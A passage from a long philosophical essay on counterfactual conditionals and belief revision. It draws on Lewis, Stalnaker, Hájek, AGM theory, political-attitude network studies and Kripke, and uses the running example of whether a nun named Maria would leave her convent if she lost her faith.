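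Lewis therefore has to reject conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "if A were true, C would be true" or "if A were true, C would not be true" is correct. He can still say that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been either Italian or not Italian, because that holds in both worlds. According to *Talking about worlds*, even Lewis conceded that it sounds like a contradiction to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been.

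Stalnaker keeps the principle. His theory requires a single closest world, and where several worlds tie for closest, he considers each admissible choice. A claim is true if it is true on every admissible choice, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Stalnaker took this method, called supervaluation, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

| If they had been compatriots ... | Choosing the world where both are Italian | Choosing the world where both are French | Stalnaker's verdict | Lewis's verdict |
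|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bizet would have been Italian | True | False | Indeterminate | False |
| Bizet would not have been Italian | False | True | Indeterminate | False |
| One or other of these two claims holds | True | True | True | False |

Each theory has an awkward result. Lewis rejects a principle most people find obvious, while Stalnaker accepts an "either-or" statement as true when neither half is determinately true.

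According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, if there are always closest worlds, conditional excluded middle amounts to the assumption that no two worlds are ever equally close. It is also equivalent to the rule that, for any possible antecedent, denying "if A, would C" is the same as asserting "if A, would not C".

English speakers seem to follow this rule. If we hear that it's not the case that Maria would leave if she lost her faith, we naturally conclude that she would stay. This is some of the best evidence for Stalnaker's view. But Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, argue that the evidence is misleading, and attribute this inference to neg-raising, which also affects how we hear "does not believe". Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, also sides with Lewis. He argues that once we separate denying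 a whole conditional from denying its consequent, counterfactuals give us no reason to doubt that every statement is either true or false.

### Why it matters whether the claim is false or indeterminate

Stalnaker tells two stories about Tweedledee and Tweedledum. In one, they toss a fair coin, and a thief takes it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the other story, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says we have little inclination to think that one of them must be right in this case.

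Hájek goes further in *Most Counterfactuals are False* and says that both men are wrong. He compares them with two people arguing about whether a bluish-green car is blue or green. The car's colour may be indeterminate, but he thinks the two men with the coin are more deeply confused, because nobody who understands that a process is chancy can think there is a particular way it would have turned out. He calls their claims false rather than indeterminate mainly because he thinks it is plainly true that the coin might have landed tails, and that this rules out the claim that it would have landed heads.

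The difference can matter to someone who has to act. Suppose Maria's aunt has left money in trust. The trustee must buy Maria a flat if it is true that she would leave the convent without her faith, and give the money to the convent if that is false. Suppose also that the worlds where she leaves and the worlds where she stays are tied for closeness. On Lewis's theory the claim is false, so the convent gets the money. But if the aunt had instead said that the convent should get the money only if it is true that Maria would *stay*, that claim would be false too, and Maria would get the flat. The outcome would depend on how the instruction was worded. On Stalnaker's theory neither instruction applies, so the trustee has to decide on some other basis, such as what the aunt was trying to achieve.

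In most decisions we can avoid the problem by using probabilities. Maria's brother might think it 50 per cent likely that she would leave, and so keep a room free for her. This common attitude is hard to reconcile with Lewis's verdict. If the brother knew that "she would leave" and "she would stay" were both false, he should give neither any credence. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, treats our divided confidence about an untossed coin as evidence for conditional excluded middle. Lewis's defenders can answer that the brother's 50 per cent is the chance that Maria leaves, given that she loses her faith. He can use that figure without believing either "would" claim. Courts find it harder to rely on a probability when the law requires a yes or no, as a New York court found in 1981 in the case of John Storar, a patient who had never been competent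 to make decisions about his treatment.

### Truths about free choices

Theologians argued about a similar question four centuries ago. Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, wanted to explain how God could plan all of history while people still chose freely. He proposed that before creating anything, God knew what each possible person would freely do in every situation. God could then decide which people to create and which situations to put them in. Molina's followers call this "middle knowledge" because it comes between God's knowledge of what is possible and his knowledge of what will happen. God could have it only if there are truths about what people would freely do in situations that never arise.

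Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, used such truths in *The Nature of Necessity* (1974). In his example, Curley Smith, the mayor of Boston, opposes a new road. The director of highways offers him $35,000 to drop his opposition, and he takes it. The director then lies awake wondering whether Curley would have taken $20,000. Plantinga thinks the question has an answer, even if only God knows it.

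Robert Adams objected in 1977 that nothing could make such an answer true. He discussed a Bible story in which David asks God whether the people of Keilah would hand him over to King Saul if he stayed in their town. God says they would, so David leaves. Adams argued that this answer is not a truth of logic. If the people's circumstances would have caused them to hand David over, they would not have done it freely, as Adams and Molina both understand freedom. Their character and intentions are not enough to make the answer true either, because free people sometimes act out of character and change their minds. Adams concluded that such facts can support only the claim that they would *probably* have handed David over.

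Plantinga replied that he was more confident that some claims about free choices are true than that every truth needs the kind of ground Adams asked for. He also asked what grounds the truth that a person freely did something yesterday. There may be nothing to cite except that the person did it. Likewise, he suggested, it may simply be a fact about Curley that he would have taken the smaller bribe. But these cases are not quite alike, because Curley's taking the $35,000 is an event that other people could have seen, whereas his taking the $20,000 never happened.

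A related reply appeals to truths about the future. Suppose Maria will freely renew her vows next June. It seems true today that she will, although nothing about today settles it. If truths about the future need nothing in the present to make them true, perhaps counterfactuals need nothing actual to make them true. The critic can answer that June will come and Maria will then renew her vows or not, but Curley will never get to answer the smaller offer.

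The philosopher Trenton Merricks rejects the demand for grounds altogether, pointing out that it causes trouble for many other truths. It is true that there are no unicorns, for example, but it is hard to find any *thing* in the world that makes it true. This weakens the demand as a general rule. However, we know that a unicorn would make the claim about unicorns false, and we cannot say anything as simple about Curley.

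Adams's objection is much weaker for anyone who thinks causes can settle a free choice. On that view, Curley's greed, his debts and the state of his brain could together make it true that he would have taken $20,000. But if free choices have no such causes, the objection applies to Maria's decision to leave, which would be a highly deliberate choice.

### Hájek's argument against nearly every "would"

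Hájek argues that the trouble with untossed coins affects almost everything we say with "would". Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, sets out the steps of the argument, which we can apply to the petrol drinker as follows:

1. If the drinker believed that the glass held petrol, there would be some chance that he did not put it down.
2. If there would be some chance of that, then he *might* not put it down.
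3. It cannot be true both that he might not put it down and that he would.
4. So it is false that he would put it down.

Hájek argues that nearly all ordinary counterfactuals are false, because there is nearly always some chance that the consequent would not hold if the antecedent did. He makes exceptions for those whose consequent follows from the antecedent, and for those that only say what would *probably* happen.

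He supports the opening step with quantum mechanics, which on a common interpretation gives very strange events a tiny chance of happening. In Stefánsson's example, a dropped plate might fly off sideways. Even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, the antecedent still covers many cases, including one where someone drops the plate in play and catches it with the other hand.

Stalnaker would resist the third step. He takes "he might not put it down" to mean that, for all the speaker knows, he would not. Saying this together with "he would put it down" would be odd, because the speaker would be claiming to know something and then admitting that they don't. But both statements could still be true. Stefánsson replies that this cannot be a complete explanation, because the plate's flying off sideways is a real physical possibility that does not depend on what anyone knows.

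We might instead say that a very high chance is good enough for "would". Hájek answers with a coin that has a one in a million chance of landing tails. Suppose that we would toss it 100 million times. If a chance of 0.999999 is enough, then the coin would land heads on the first toss, and on the second, and on every other toss. We can normally join consequents together: if Maria would sell her books and would move to Leeds, then she would do both. This principle is called agglomeration. It follows that the coin would land heads 100 million times in a row. But the chance of that is

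0.999999^100,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

and the expected number of tails is 100. So by the same standard, the coin would *not* land heads every time, and we have contradicted ourselves. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because we can always imagine a more biased coin and more tosses. Hájek concludes that no chance short of 1 is high enough.

### Unsettled claims and extra facts

Kocurek thinks Hájek's argument is partly right but proves less than Hájek supposes. He compares counterfactuals with claims about the future. There is some chance that the drinker will not wake up tomorrow, so it is not *settled* that he will, but it may still be true. In the same way, Kocurek argues, the possibility that the drinker might not put the glass down shows that "he would put it down" is not settled, not that it is false. This view also fits how we assign probabilities. We can be 50 per cent confident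 that a fair coin would land heads if we tossed it, although we are certain that its chance of landing heads would not be 1.

Hájek replies, much as Molina's critics did, that claims about the future "all face their moment of reckoning", while claims about untossed coins never do. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that it explains why it would be a mistake to think a chancy counterfactual is true.

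Stefánsson proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which he calls "counterfacts", and that ordinary facts do not determine them. Either it is a fact that Bizet and Verdi would both have been French if they had been compatriots, or it is a fact that they would not. We could not find out which by learning more about their lives. This lets him keep both conditional excluded middle and the claim about the plate. It also means that there is a definite fact about whether Maria would leave before Easter, even if her character traits are evenly balanced. Stefánsson admits that many people will find counterfacts hard to accept, but he thinks it is worse to say that most of our counterfactuals are false.

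Hájek objects that the theory requires far too many facts. Even if we never toss a certain coin, there must be an exact number of times it would have landed heads in 1,000 tosses, and a fact about every other detail of every situation that never arose. He also thinks the theory leads to a worse kind of scepticism than his own, because we would have little hope of knowing such facts. And he thinks conditional excluded middle gets much of its appeal from a confusion. In every closest world where the composers are compatriots, Bizet has some nationality, but it doesn't follow that he has the same nationality in all of them.

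Stefánsson's proposal is no more comforting for Maria's brother, who wanted to know what she would do. On this proposal, there is an answer, but nothing about Maria explains it.

### Ignoring the exceptions

Contextualists, who let ordinary speakers ignore far-fetched possibilities, explain this in several ways. The survey *Should We Be Skeptics or Contextualists About Counterfactual Conditionals?* describes Karen Lewis's version, in which the closest worlds must be relevant to the conversation as well as similar to ours. This helps explain why the order of remarks matters. We can say, "If Maria lost her faith, she would leave, but if she lost her faith and the prioress fell ill, she would stay." The reverse order sounds wrong, because once someone has mentioned the illness, we can no longer ignore it.

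On a different contextualist theory, "would" means something like "would very probably". Hájek objects with the example of a doctor who tells a patient, "If you took this pill, you would survive." The patient takes it and dies. The family has a much better case against this doctor than against one who said the patient would *very probably* survive.

Sandgren and Steele (2020), in *Levelling counterfactual scepticism*, reply by comparing counterfactuals to scientific laws, many of which hold only if nothing interferes. For example, biologists say that offspring get one copy of each gene from each parent, although there are rare exceptions. On their account, a counterfactual belongs to some field of inquiry, and its antecedent tacitly includes "in fitting circumstances", that is, where the regularities of that field hold undisturbed. The field may be as large as human psychology or as small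 as the effect that one woman, Alice, has on parties. "If Alice came to the party, it would be fun" can then be true even though the house might catch fire.

This works well for the drinker. People who do not want to be poisoned put down glasses they believe contain petrol, and a sudden faint counts as interference. But Sandgren and Steele do not claim to rescue every counterfactual, and they say that "if you tossed the coin, it would land heads" is still false because a coin can land tails without interference. Maria could well be like the coin. She could stay in the convent because she loves the other sisters, without any fire or illness to keep her there. It is also hard to identify the regularity we are relying on. It might be how nuns behave when they stop believing, or how Maria behaves when something disappoints her, and these may support different answers.

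The survey's objection about Sophie at the parade also applies to the tacit clause. If Maria actually lost her faith but stayed to nurse a sick sister, someone who had said she would leave could refuse to admit the mistake by saying that the circumstances were not fitting.

### Scepticism about the future

Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, argues that anyone who accepts Hájek's reasoning has to give up most of what we know about the future. Suppose that a woman sees a plate slip from her friend's hands, but cannot see which hand dropped it. She knows that it will smash. Boylan's argument then runs like this:

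1. Since she knows that the plate will smash, she also knows that either it did not fall from the left hand or it will smash.
2. For all she knows, it did fall from the left hand. So she can conclude, and know, that *if* it fell from the left hand, it will smash.
3. But there is a tiny chance that a plate falling from the left hand will not smash. If chances undermine ordinary "if" claims as they are supposed to undermine "would" claims, this "if" claim is false, and nobody can know something false.
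4. So she did not know that the plate would smash after all.

Hájek could say that chances undermine only counterfactuals. Boylan answers that counterfactuals and conditionals about the future sound equally bad when we add that there is a chance of the opposite outcome. He also argues directly from counterfactuals to the future, using the principle that someone who knows "if she drops it, it will smash" usually also knows "if she dropped it, it would smash."

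He admits that this principle has exceptions. Suppose we know that either the butler or the gardener means to murder the Count, and that the other is harmless. We know that if the butler does not try, the gardener will. But we do not know that if the butler were not to try, the gardener *would*, since the gardener may be the harmless one. Boylan replies that the butler's not trying would only be evidence about the gardener, whereas dropping a plate makes it smash.

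Boylan's argument is a good reason not to single out counterfactuals for doubt. If we can know that a plate will smash despite a tiny chance that it won't, we can also know that it would have smashed. He thinks a full answer to the sceptic probably also requires the standards for "knowing" something to vary with the conversation.

His comparison with the future also helps separate the two main cases. If we learned that the drinker was about to find out what was in his glass, we would know he would put it down, but if we learned that Maria was going to lose her faith next March, we would not know from that alone that she would leave. We can therefore reject Hájek's scepticism and still doubt the claim about Maria.

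### What changes when the belief changes

Most of these problems have nothing to do with belief. Take the claim that if the convent burned down, Maria would go to live with her brother. Hájek would call the claim false because there is some chance that she would not. She might be equally fond of a cousin, creating a tie. Her decision would be free, so Adams would ask what makes the claim true. The claim is still fairly easy to assess, because the fire would leave her character as it is. We can look at how she feels about her brother now and expect her to feel the same way after the fire. Likewise, danger would have tested Jones's character without first replacing it.

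When we suppose that Maria has lost her faith, we may remove some of the facts we were relying on for an answer. She keeps her promises, which is a reason to think she would stay. But if she keeps them partly because she believes that God hears them, she might lose this tendency along with her faith. The philosopher C. B. Martin described dispositions that behave this way. If a live wire is attached to a device that cuts off the current whenever anything touches it, we cannot infer from the wire being live that it would shock someone who touched it.

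We also imagine the drinker with a different belief, but he would still want not to be poisoned. Even Maria would be only partly changed, since she would still be nearly sixty and have no savings. We may also have evidence of how she changes when she loses a conviction. If she found out at twenty-five that her father was a liar and kept visiting him every week, we have some reason to think her loyalties can outlast the beliefs they grew from. This evidence is weaker than our evidence about the drinker, because she had never built her life on her father's honesty.

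For much of the rest, we cannot tell what would survive without answering another question of the same kind. Whether Maria would leave depends on whether she would still feel bound by her vows if she did not believe in God, and we cannot answer that just by observing how strongly she feels bound by them now.

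## Changing one belief and as little else as possible

One way to find out whether Maria would still feel bound by her vows is to list her beliefs, remove her belief in God, and see what else has to go. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such changes, called "belief revision", since the 1980s. Computer scientists wanted databases to stay consistent when someone changed an entry, while philosophers wanted to know what else a rational person gives up when they give up a belief. Some philosophers hoped the answer would also explain conditionals.

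### Ramsey's test

The Ramsey test is a procedure that Stalnaker took from Frank Ramsey. As Lindström puts it in *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, we should accept "If A, then B" if and only if we should believe B after revising our beliefs with A as new information. For example, you should accept "If the butler did not do it, then the gardener did" if it would be reasonable for you to believe that the gardener was guilty after learning that the butler was innocent.

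This test revises the beliefs of the person judging the conditional. Suppose Maria's brother wonders whether she would leave if she did not believe in God. He adds "Maria does not believe in God" to his own beliefs, adjusts them, and sees whether he now expects her to leave. But he can hardly expect anything without some view of what else Maria would then believe, so he also has to revise her beliefs on her behalf, starting from what she believes rather than what he does.

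### Giving up a belief

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, set out what became the standard theory of such revisions, known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from its members. Nobody really believes all the consequences of their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore proposed that we read K as everything the person is *committed* to believing. K can change in three ways:

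- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

We can build revision out of the other two operations. To revise by p, first give up not-p, then add p. In symbols, with ¬ for "not", this is the Levi identity:

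K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose the petrol drinker learns what is in his glass. Until now he has believed that it holds gin, that nothing is both gin and petrol, that the contents are safe to drink, and that petrol is not. The first two beliefs together imply that the glass does not hold petrol, and so do the last two. Before he can add the belief that it does, he has to give up one belief from each pair. He gives up his beliefs about this glass and keeps his general knowledge. Then he adds that the glass holds petrol, and it follows that he should not drink from it.

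Now suppose that Maria has these three beliefs:

- God called me.
- A call from God binds the person called.
- I am bound.

If Maria stops believing that she is bound, she cannot drop that belief alone, because it follows from the other two. She can keep "God called me" and drop "A call from God binds", or do the reverse. Each choice leaves her with a maximal set, meaning that keeping any more of the three beliefs would commit her to "I am bound" again. In AGM, a person selects the best of the maximal sets and keeps only the beliefs they share. If Maria thinks the two sets are equally good, she has to select both, and then she keeps neither "God called me" nor "A call from God binds".

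### Where the ranking comes from

Peter Gärdenfors proposed breaking such ties by entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly we should give them up. On his account, a belief ranks higher if it is more useful in inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature usually rank above single facts because they explain more. By this standard, Maria should keep "A call from God binds", which is a general principle, and give up "God called me", which is about a single event thirty years ago. But Maria may be more reluctant to give up "God called me", because she remembers the night she felt called and knows only from books what a call requires.

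In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott explains that one belief is more entrenched than another if a person would keep it and drop the other on learning, or supposing, that they are not both true. He adds that we can think of the ranking as a "revealed preference", the economist's term for a preference inferred from choices. On this reading, the ranking is a fact about Maria only if there are already facts about what she would give up, so it cannot explain why she would give up one belief and not the other. Gärdenfors's reading avoids this circle, because we can judge how useful a belief is without asking what Maria would do. But it gives a ranking that would be sensible for her to have, and she may not have it.

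Earlier occasions when two of her convictions clashed could still give us some evidence about her actual ranking. In *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, Rott (1999) suggests representing what a person believes by a function that takes any sequence of new information and gives the resulting beliefs. Her responses to new information would then be part of her present state of mind.

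Such a function has an answer for every sequence, but Maria probably does not. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz dropped the assumption that any two beliefs can be compared for entrenchment, so a contraction can have several admissible results. If Maria has never had to choose between trusting her call and trusting the principle, her ranking may not compare these two beliefs. It would then be indeterminate which she would keep.

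### When the support is gone

Removing "God called me" raises a different problem. The other two beliefs on Maria's list do not imply that God called her, so she can keep both without contradiction. If she keeps every listed belief that consistency allows, she will still believe that she is bound, although she no longer thinks God called her. If she drops beliefs that have lost their support, she will stop believing that she is bound.

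The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others developed the second approach using belief bases. A belief base contains only the beliefs a person holds independently of other beliefs. Everything else is "merely derived", and the person automatically loses it when she loses the beliefs it came from. If Maria's base contains only "God called me" and "A call from God binds", then "I am bound" is merely derived, and she loses it with her belief in the call. But if she also holds "I am bound" independently, perhaps because she gave her word in front of the whole community, she keeps it.

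Two people can hold all the same beliefs and still disagree after giving up the same one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both think that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her not to.

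AGM can produce either result for Maria, but only with a ranking. K includes every logical consequence of her beliefs, so it contains "If I am bound, then God called me" because she believes that God called her. That sentence and "I am bound" together imply the belief she is giving up, so she has to drop one of the two. A belief base explains the choice better because it records which beliefs she held for their own sake.

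The philosopher Gilbert Harman discussed a similar contrast in his 1986 book *Change in View*. On a foundations theory, people should keep track of their reasons for a belief and drop it when those reasons are gone. On a coherence theory, they may keep the belief until they have a particular reason to drop it. Harman preferred the coherence theory, partly because people rarely remember why they came to believe something. But he thought a person should give up a belief if she actually believes that her reasons for it were bad. If Maria remembers that she considers herself bound only because God called her, she should stop considering herself bound. If thirty years of convent life have left her unable to say why she feels bound, Harman would let her go on believing that she is.

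AGM should not be equated with the coherence theory, though, or belief bases with the foundations theory. Someone who thinks Paris is the capital of France is also committed to "Either Paris or Rome is the capital of France". A coherence theorist need not want them to keep this commitment after they change their mind about Paris.

The drinker's case does not depend on any of this. He has to give up "The contents are safe to drink" whether or not he remembers how he came to believe it, because it contradicts what he now believes about petrol. Merely losing her belief in the call gives Maria no new belief that contradicts "I am bound."

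### What makes a belief central

A belief can be central because much else depends on it, because it is hard to give up, or because it matters to how someone understands herself.

W. V. Quine compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, we can choose which beliefs to revise, and Quine thought we should disturb the rest as little as possible. We seldom revise beliefs near the middle because they have so many connections that changing them would disturb many others. The psychologist Milton Rokeach also defined central beliefs by their connections and expected them to resist change.

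But a belief can be central in one way and not in another. Maria's belief that today is Tuesday supports many others, about who is cooking, which psalms the sisters will sing and when the doctor will come, but she would give it up after one look at a newspaper. Nobody could persuade her that her childhood home had no staircase, though hardly anything in her present life depends on it. She also thinks of herself as a daughter whose mother forgave her for entering the convent. Little else follows from this belief, and a single letter could overturn it, but losing it would change how she sees her life.

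Maria's belief in God is probably central in all of these ways. Its connections make it hard to work out what else would change if she lost it, and its resistance to revision makes it hard to imagine how she would lose it at all. When her friend says that without it "she wouldn't be Maria", the friend is probably thinking of its importance to her self-understanding.

### Networks of attitudes

Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether well-connected attitudes are harder to change, and whether changing one attitude moves others. They have mostly studied politics in the United States. *The structure of mass political belief systems* summarises the views of the political scientist Philip Converse, the starting point for much of this work. Converse distinguished two kinds of constraint. Static constraint lets us predict some of a person's attitudes from others, while dynamic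 constraint means that a change in one attitude requires changes in others. Some constraints are logical, since nobody can consistently call for more spending, less revenue and a balanced budget. Other constraints are not, such as the tendency of people who favour military spending to favour the death penalty as well. Maria has both sorts of connection, because "I am bound" follows logically from two of her other beliefs, while her loyalty to the sisters only developed alongside her vocation.

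Earlier researchers usually estimated these networks from correlations across many people, which may not match the connections in any one person's mind. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) instead used a task that measures the connections between each person's political attitudes separately. It reported four studies, with 387, 389, 598 and 1,156 Americans. Political identities, such as attachment to a party, were more central than policy views. In the two studies that followed people over time, central attitudes were more stable than peripheral ones.

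But an attitude that is stable over time can still change in response to argument. *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change* reports panel studies with 2,731 people and experiments with 2,195. Central attitudes were again more stable, and people reacted more negatively to messages against their central attitudes and thought less of the arguments. Yet the messages changed central attitudes about as much as peripheral ones. In *Inter attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, Brandt and Vallabha (2023) had also found no evidence that central attitudes were harder to change. They ran three experiments, one with 890 conservatives and two with 1,305 and 1,293 liberals, and nine of their twelve attempts at persuasion worked. Cassario and Brandt point out that those experiments covered only policy issues and left out identities,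 which may be the most central attitudes of all. Even so, having many connections seems to protect an attitude from direct argument less than Quine's picture would lead us to expect.

The evidence on whether a change spreads is mixed. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) ran two experiments with about 3,000 people each. They measured everyone's attitudes and mapped the connections between them across the sample as a network. Later they randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment meant to change one attitude, such as their view of banking or terrorism. The targeted attitudes changed and so did others, and attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more.

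*Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (Keskintürk, 2025) found no such spread. Keskintürk suggested that people bring a related belief into line only when the discomfort of inconsistency outweighs the effort of searching their memory. If so, reminding them of the connection should help. He gave some of his 2,414 respondents information about income inequality and others information about social mobility. Some also read a sentence saying that experts think the two may be connected. The information changed beliefs about the topic it covered but had no clear effect on beliefs about the other topic, even with the reminder. The estimates with the reminder were imprecise, so a small effect remains possible.

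Which belief is changed may matter more than how many connections it has. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) describes experiments in which language models first asked people about an attitude they held strongly and the belief they considered central to it. Participants then read an argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or an unrelated text. Arguments against the belief people had named had larger and longer-lasting effects. For persuasion, *Cognitive structural approach to message design* (2026) recommends finding and targeting concepts with many connections because changing them should affect judgment and behavior most, although the support so far is preliminary.

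These experiments shift political opinions slightly, and none of them removes a belief central to someone's life. But they suggest that when people change one belief, they often leave related beliefs unchanged. If Maria lost her faith, she might still believe she was bound, simply because she had not reconsidered that belief. Belief bases may then be a better guide to what she ought to conclude than to what she would believe the following week.

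### Is any change the smallest?

The phrase "as little else as possible" suggests that we could compare the possible results of a revision and choose the one that differs least from what the person believed before. Supporters of AGM often describe the theory this way. Rott says he has done so too, but he thinks the description is wrong.

Suppose Maria comes to believe that God did not call her. She might still believe that her vow binds her, or she might come to believe that it does not. Neither set of changes includes the other, although the first looks smaller because it reverses only one belief. If she still believes she is bound, she gains a belief that she would not otherwise get: "God did not call me, and I am bound all the same." If she comes to believe she is not bound, she loses a belief that she would otherwise have kept: "Either God called me or I am bound." Rott proves that the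 same is true of any two different revisions that accept the same new belief in place of an old one it contradicts, as long as each resulting set of beliefs is consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

We could try to get around the proof by giving some beliefs more weight than others. Whether Maria still thinks she is bound would then depend on the weights, and we would have to explain where they came from.

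AGM's basic rules do not even prevent needless losses of belief. They allow someone who accepts a belief that contradicts her old ones to keep only that belief and its consequences. If Maria decided that God did not call her, she could also lose her belief about her brother's name. Other logicians have added rules that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. These would protect her belief about her brother's name, but they would not settle whether she still believes she is bound, because that belief is related to the call.

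Recovery, an AGM rule for contraction, does seem to demand that we lose as little as possible. It requires that if we give up a belief and then accept it again, we get back everything we lost with it. But suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then find out that the book is a novel. You stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Recovery now requires you to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although your only source for that was the novel.

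A person may give up the more entrenched of two beliefs and keep the less entrenched one. Suppose Maria finds it fairly easy to imagine that she is bound although God never called her, harder to imagine that God called her without binding her, and hardest to imagine that she is neither called nor bound. If she learned that "God called me" and "A call from God binds" were not both true, she would give up the first, so it is the less entrenched. If she learns instead that she is not bound, this rules out what she found easiest to imagine, and the next easiest is that God called her without binding her. So she keeps "God called me" and gives up "A call from God binds". Rott shows that standard theories allow this whenever two beliefs jointly imply something stronger than what the person has to give up, as they do here. The logician Adam Grove had shown that revising beliefs by entrenchment amounts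 to choosing the closest worlds, with closeness measured from what the person believes and not from how things actually are.

### Three friends and two letters

AGM is also hard to combine with the Ramsey test. Gärdenfors proved this in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986), assuming that conditionals belong in K like any other beliefs. His proof relies on Preservation, the rule that new information consistent with our beliefs should not make us give any of them up.

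Suppose Anna knows that Maria has had a letter from her brother, but has no idea whether the bishop has written. Ben knows that the bishop has written, but has no idea about the brother. Clare believes everything that Anna believes and everything that Ben believes. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Anna learned that at most one of the two letters had come, she would still believe in the brother's letter, by Preservation. So by the Ramsey test she already accepts "If at most one letter came, the brother's came."
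2. In the same way, Ben already accepts "If at most one letter came, the bishop's came."
3. Clare shares all their beliefs, so she accepts both conditionals.
4. If Clare then learned that at most one letter had come, she would have to believe that both had come. But this news is perfectly consistent, and revising by it should not lead to a contradiction.

Gärdenfors concluded that we must give up either the Ramsey test or Preservation. It is more natural to say that Clare can share all of Anna's and Ben's factual beliefs without sharing their conditionals. Levi allows for this by denying that conditionals are true or false, so they do not belong in K. Lindström thinks conditionals can be true or false, but that the same words express different claims when the speakers have different beliefs. He imagines accepting that an old oak tree will still stand if there is a storm tomorrow, and then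 learning that it is full of termites. He would give up the conditional without giving up any of his factual beliefs. Similarly, once Maria's brother learns that she has no savings, he might stop thinking that she will leave if she loses her faith.

*Belief-Revision, the Ramsey Test, Monotonicity, and the So-Called Impossibility Results* (2008) rejects the usual interpretation of Gärdenfors's theorem. In *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*, Leitgeb classifies the possible ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion and develops one on which conditionals guide inference rather than describe anything. No treatment is generally accepted.

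If Levi's reply also covers "would" conditionals, Maria's brother can be right to accept that she would leave even though it is not *true* that she would. On Lindström's view, her brother and the prioress could make different predictions and both speak truly, because they start from different beliefs. But Lindström mainly discusses conditionals like the one about the butler, and it is less plausible that what Maria would do depends on what her relatives believe.

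### Learning and supposing

AGM describes how beliefs respond to new information, which is not quite what we want to know about Maria. She would normally have some reason for giving up her faith. If a book convinced her that there is no God, she would also believe that the book's arguments were good. If the prioress convinced her, she would wonder why the prioress had stayed. When we merely suppose that Maria does not believe in God, we give her no source for her new view.

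She might also refuse to change her mind. Some versions of the theory give each person a set of core beliefs and let her reject any information that conflicts with them. If belief in God is one of Maria's core beliefs, she would believe just what she believes now even if someone told her that there is no God. But this does not tell us what she would do if she did not believe in God, because to answer that we have to suppose that she lacks the belief, however firmly she actually holds it.

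We also have to be careful about how we change our own beliefs. Logicians distinguish revision, which is for learning more about an unchanged world, from updating, which is for learning that the world has changed. Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book, you can conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells you that a visitor has since put a book there, you can't conclude that, because the magazine may have been there already.

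If we learned that Maria does not believe in God, we would have to reconsider her past, and might decide that she had been pretending for years. If we instead suppose that she loses her belief today, we keep her past as it was and work out what would happen next. This second method, updating, is therefore closer to what most people mean when they ask what she would do if she didn't believe. We still have to say how losing the belief would affect her other beliefs, which we can't observe because she hasn't lost it.

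Whether Maria leaves also depends on what she wants, but K contains only beliefs. Logicians have adapted AGM to preferences by using sentences such as "Staying is at least as good as leaving" and changing some of the rules. We would then have to ask whether Maria prefers staying for its own sake or only because she believes God wants her to stay.

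## Who the counterfactual is about

When we imagine Maria without her faith and work out what else would change, we assume that the woman we imagine is still Maria. The philosopher Saul Kripke thought we don't have to establish this by looking at what the woman is like, because we can simply say that we are talking about Maria. David Lewis thought the imagined woman stands in for Maria because the two resemble each other.

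Kripke's view allows the same individual to exist in more than one possible world, which philosophers call "transworld identity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* describes Alvin Plantinga's modest reading of the phrase. On this reading, saying that the novelist George Eliot exists in a world where she is a scientist means only that, if things had gone that way, she would have existed and been a scientist.

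### Names and origins

Kripke argues in *Naming and Necessity* that we make up possible worlds by describing them, so we can include Maria in the description. He warned against thinking of a possible world as a foreign country that we watch through a telescope, where we might see a grey-haired schoolteacher and have to work out from her looks and habits whether she was Maria. When we say that Richard Nixon might have lost the 1968 election, we are talking about what might have happened to that man. We don't first have to find someone in another world who is enough like him.

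Kripke called names "rigid designators", meaning that a name picks out the same individual in every possible world where that individual exists. Most descriptions are not rigid. If Maria is the convent's bookkeeper, "the convent's bookkeeper" picks out a different person in a world where Maria exists but someone else has the job, while "Maria" still picks out Maria.

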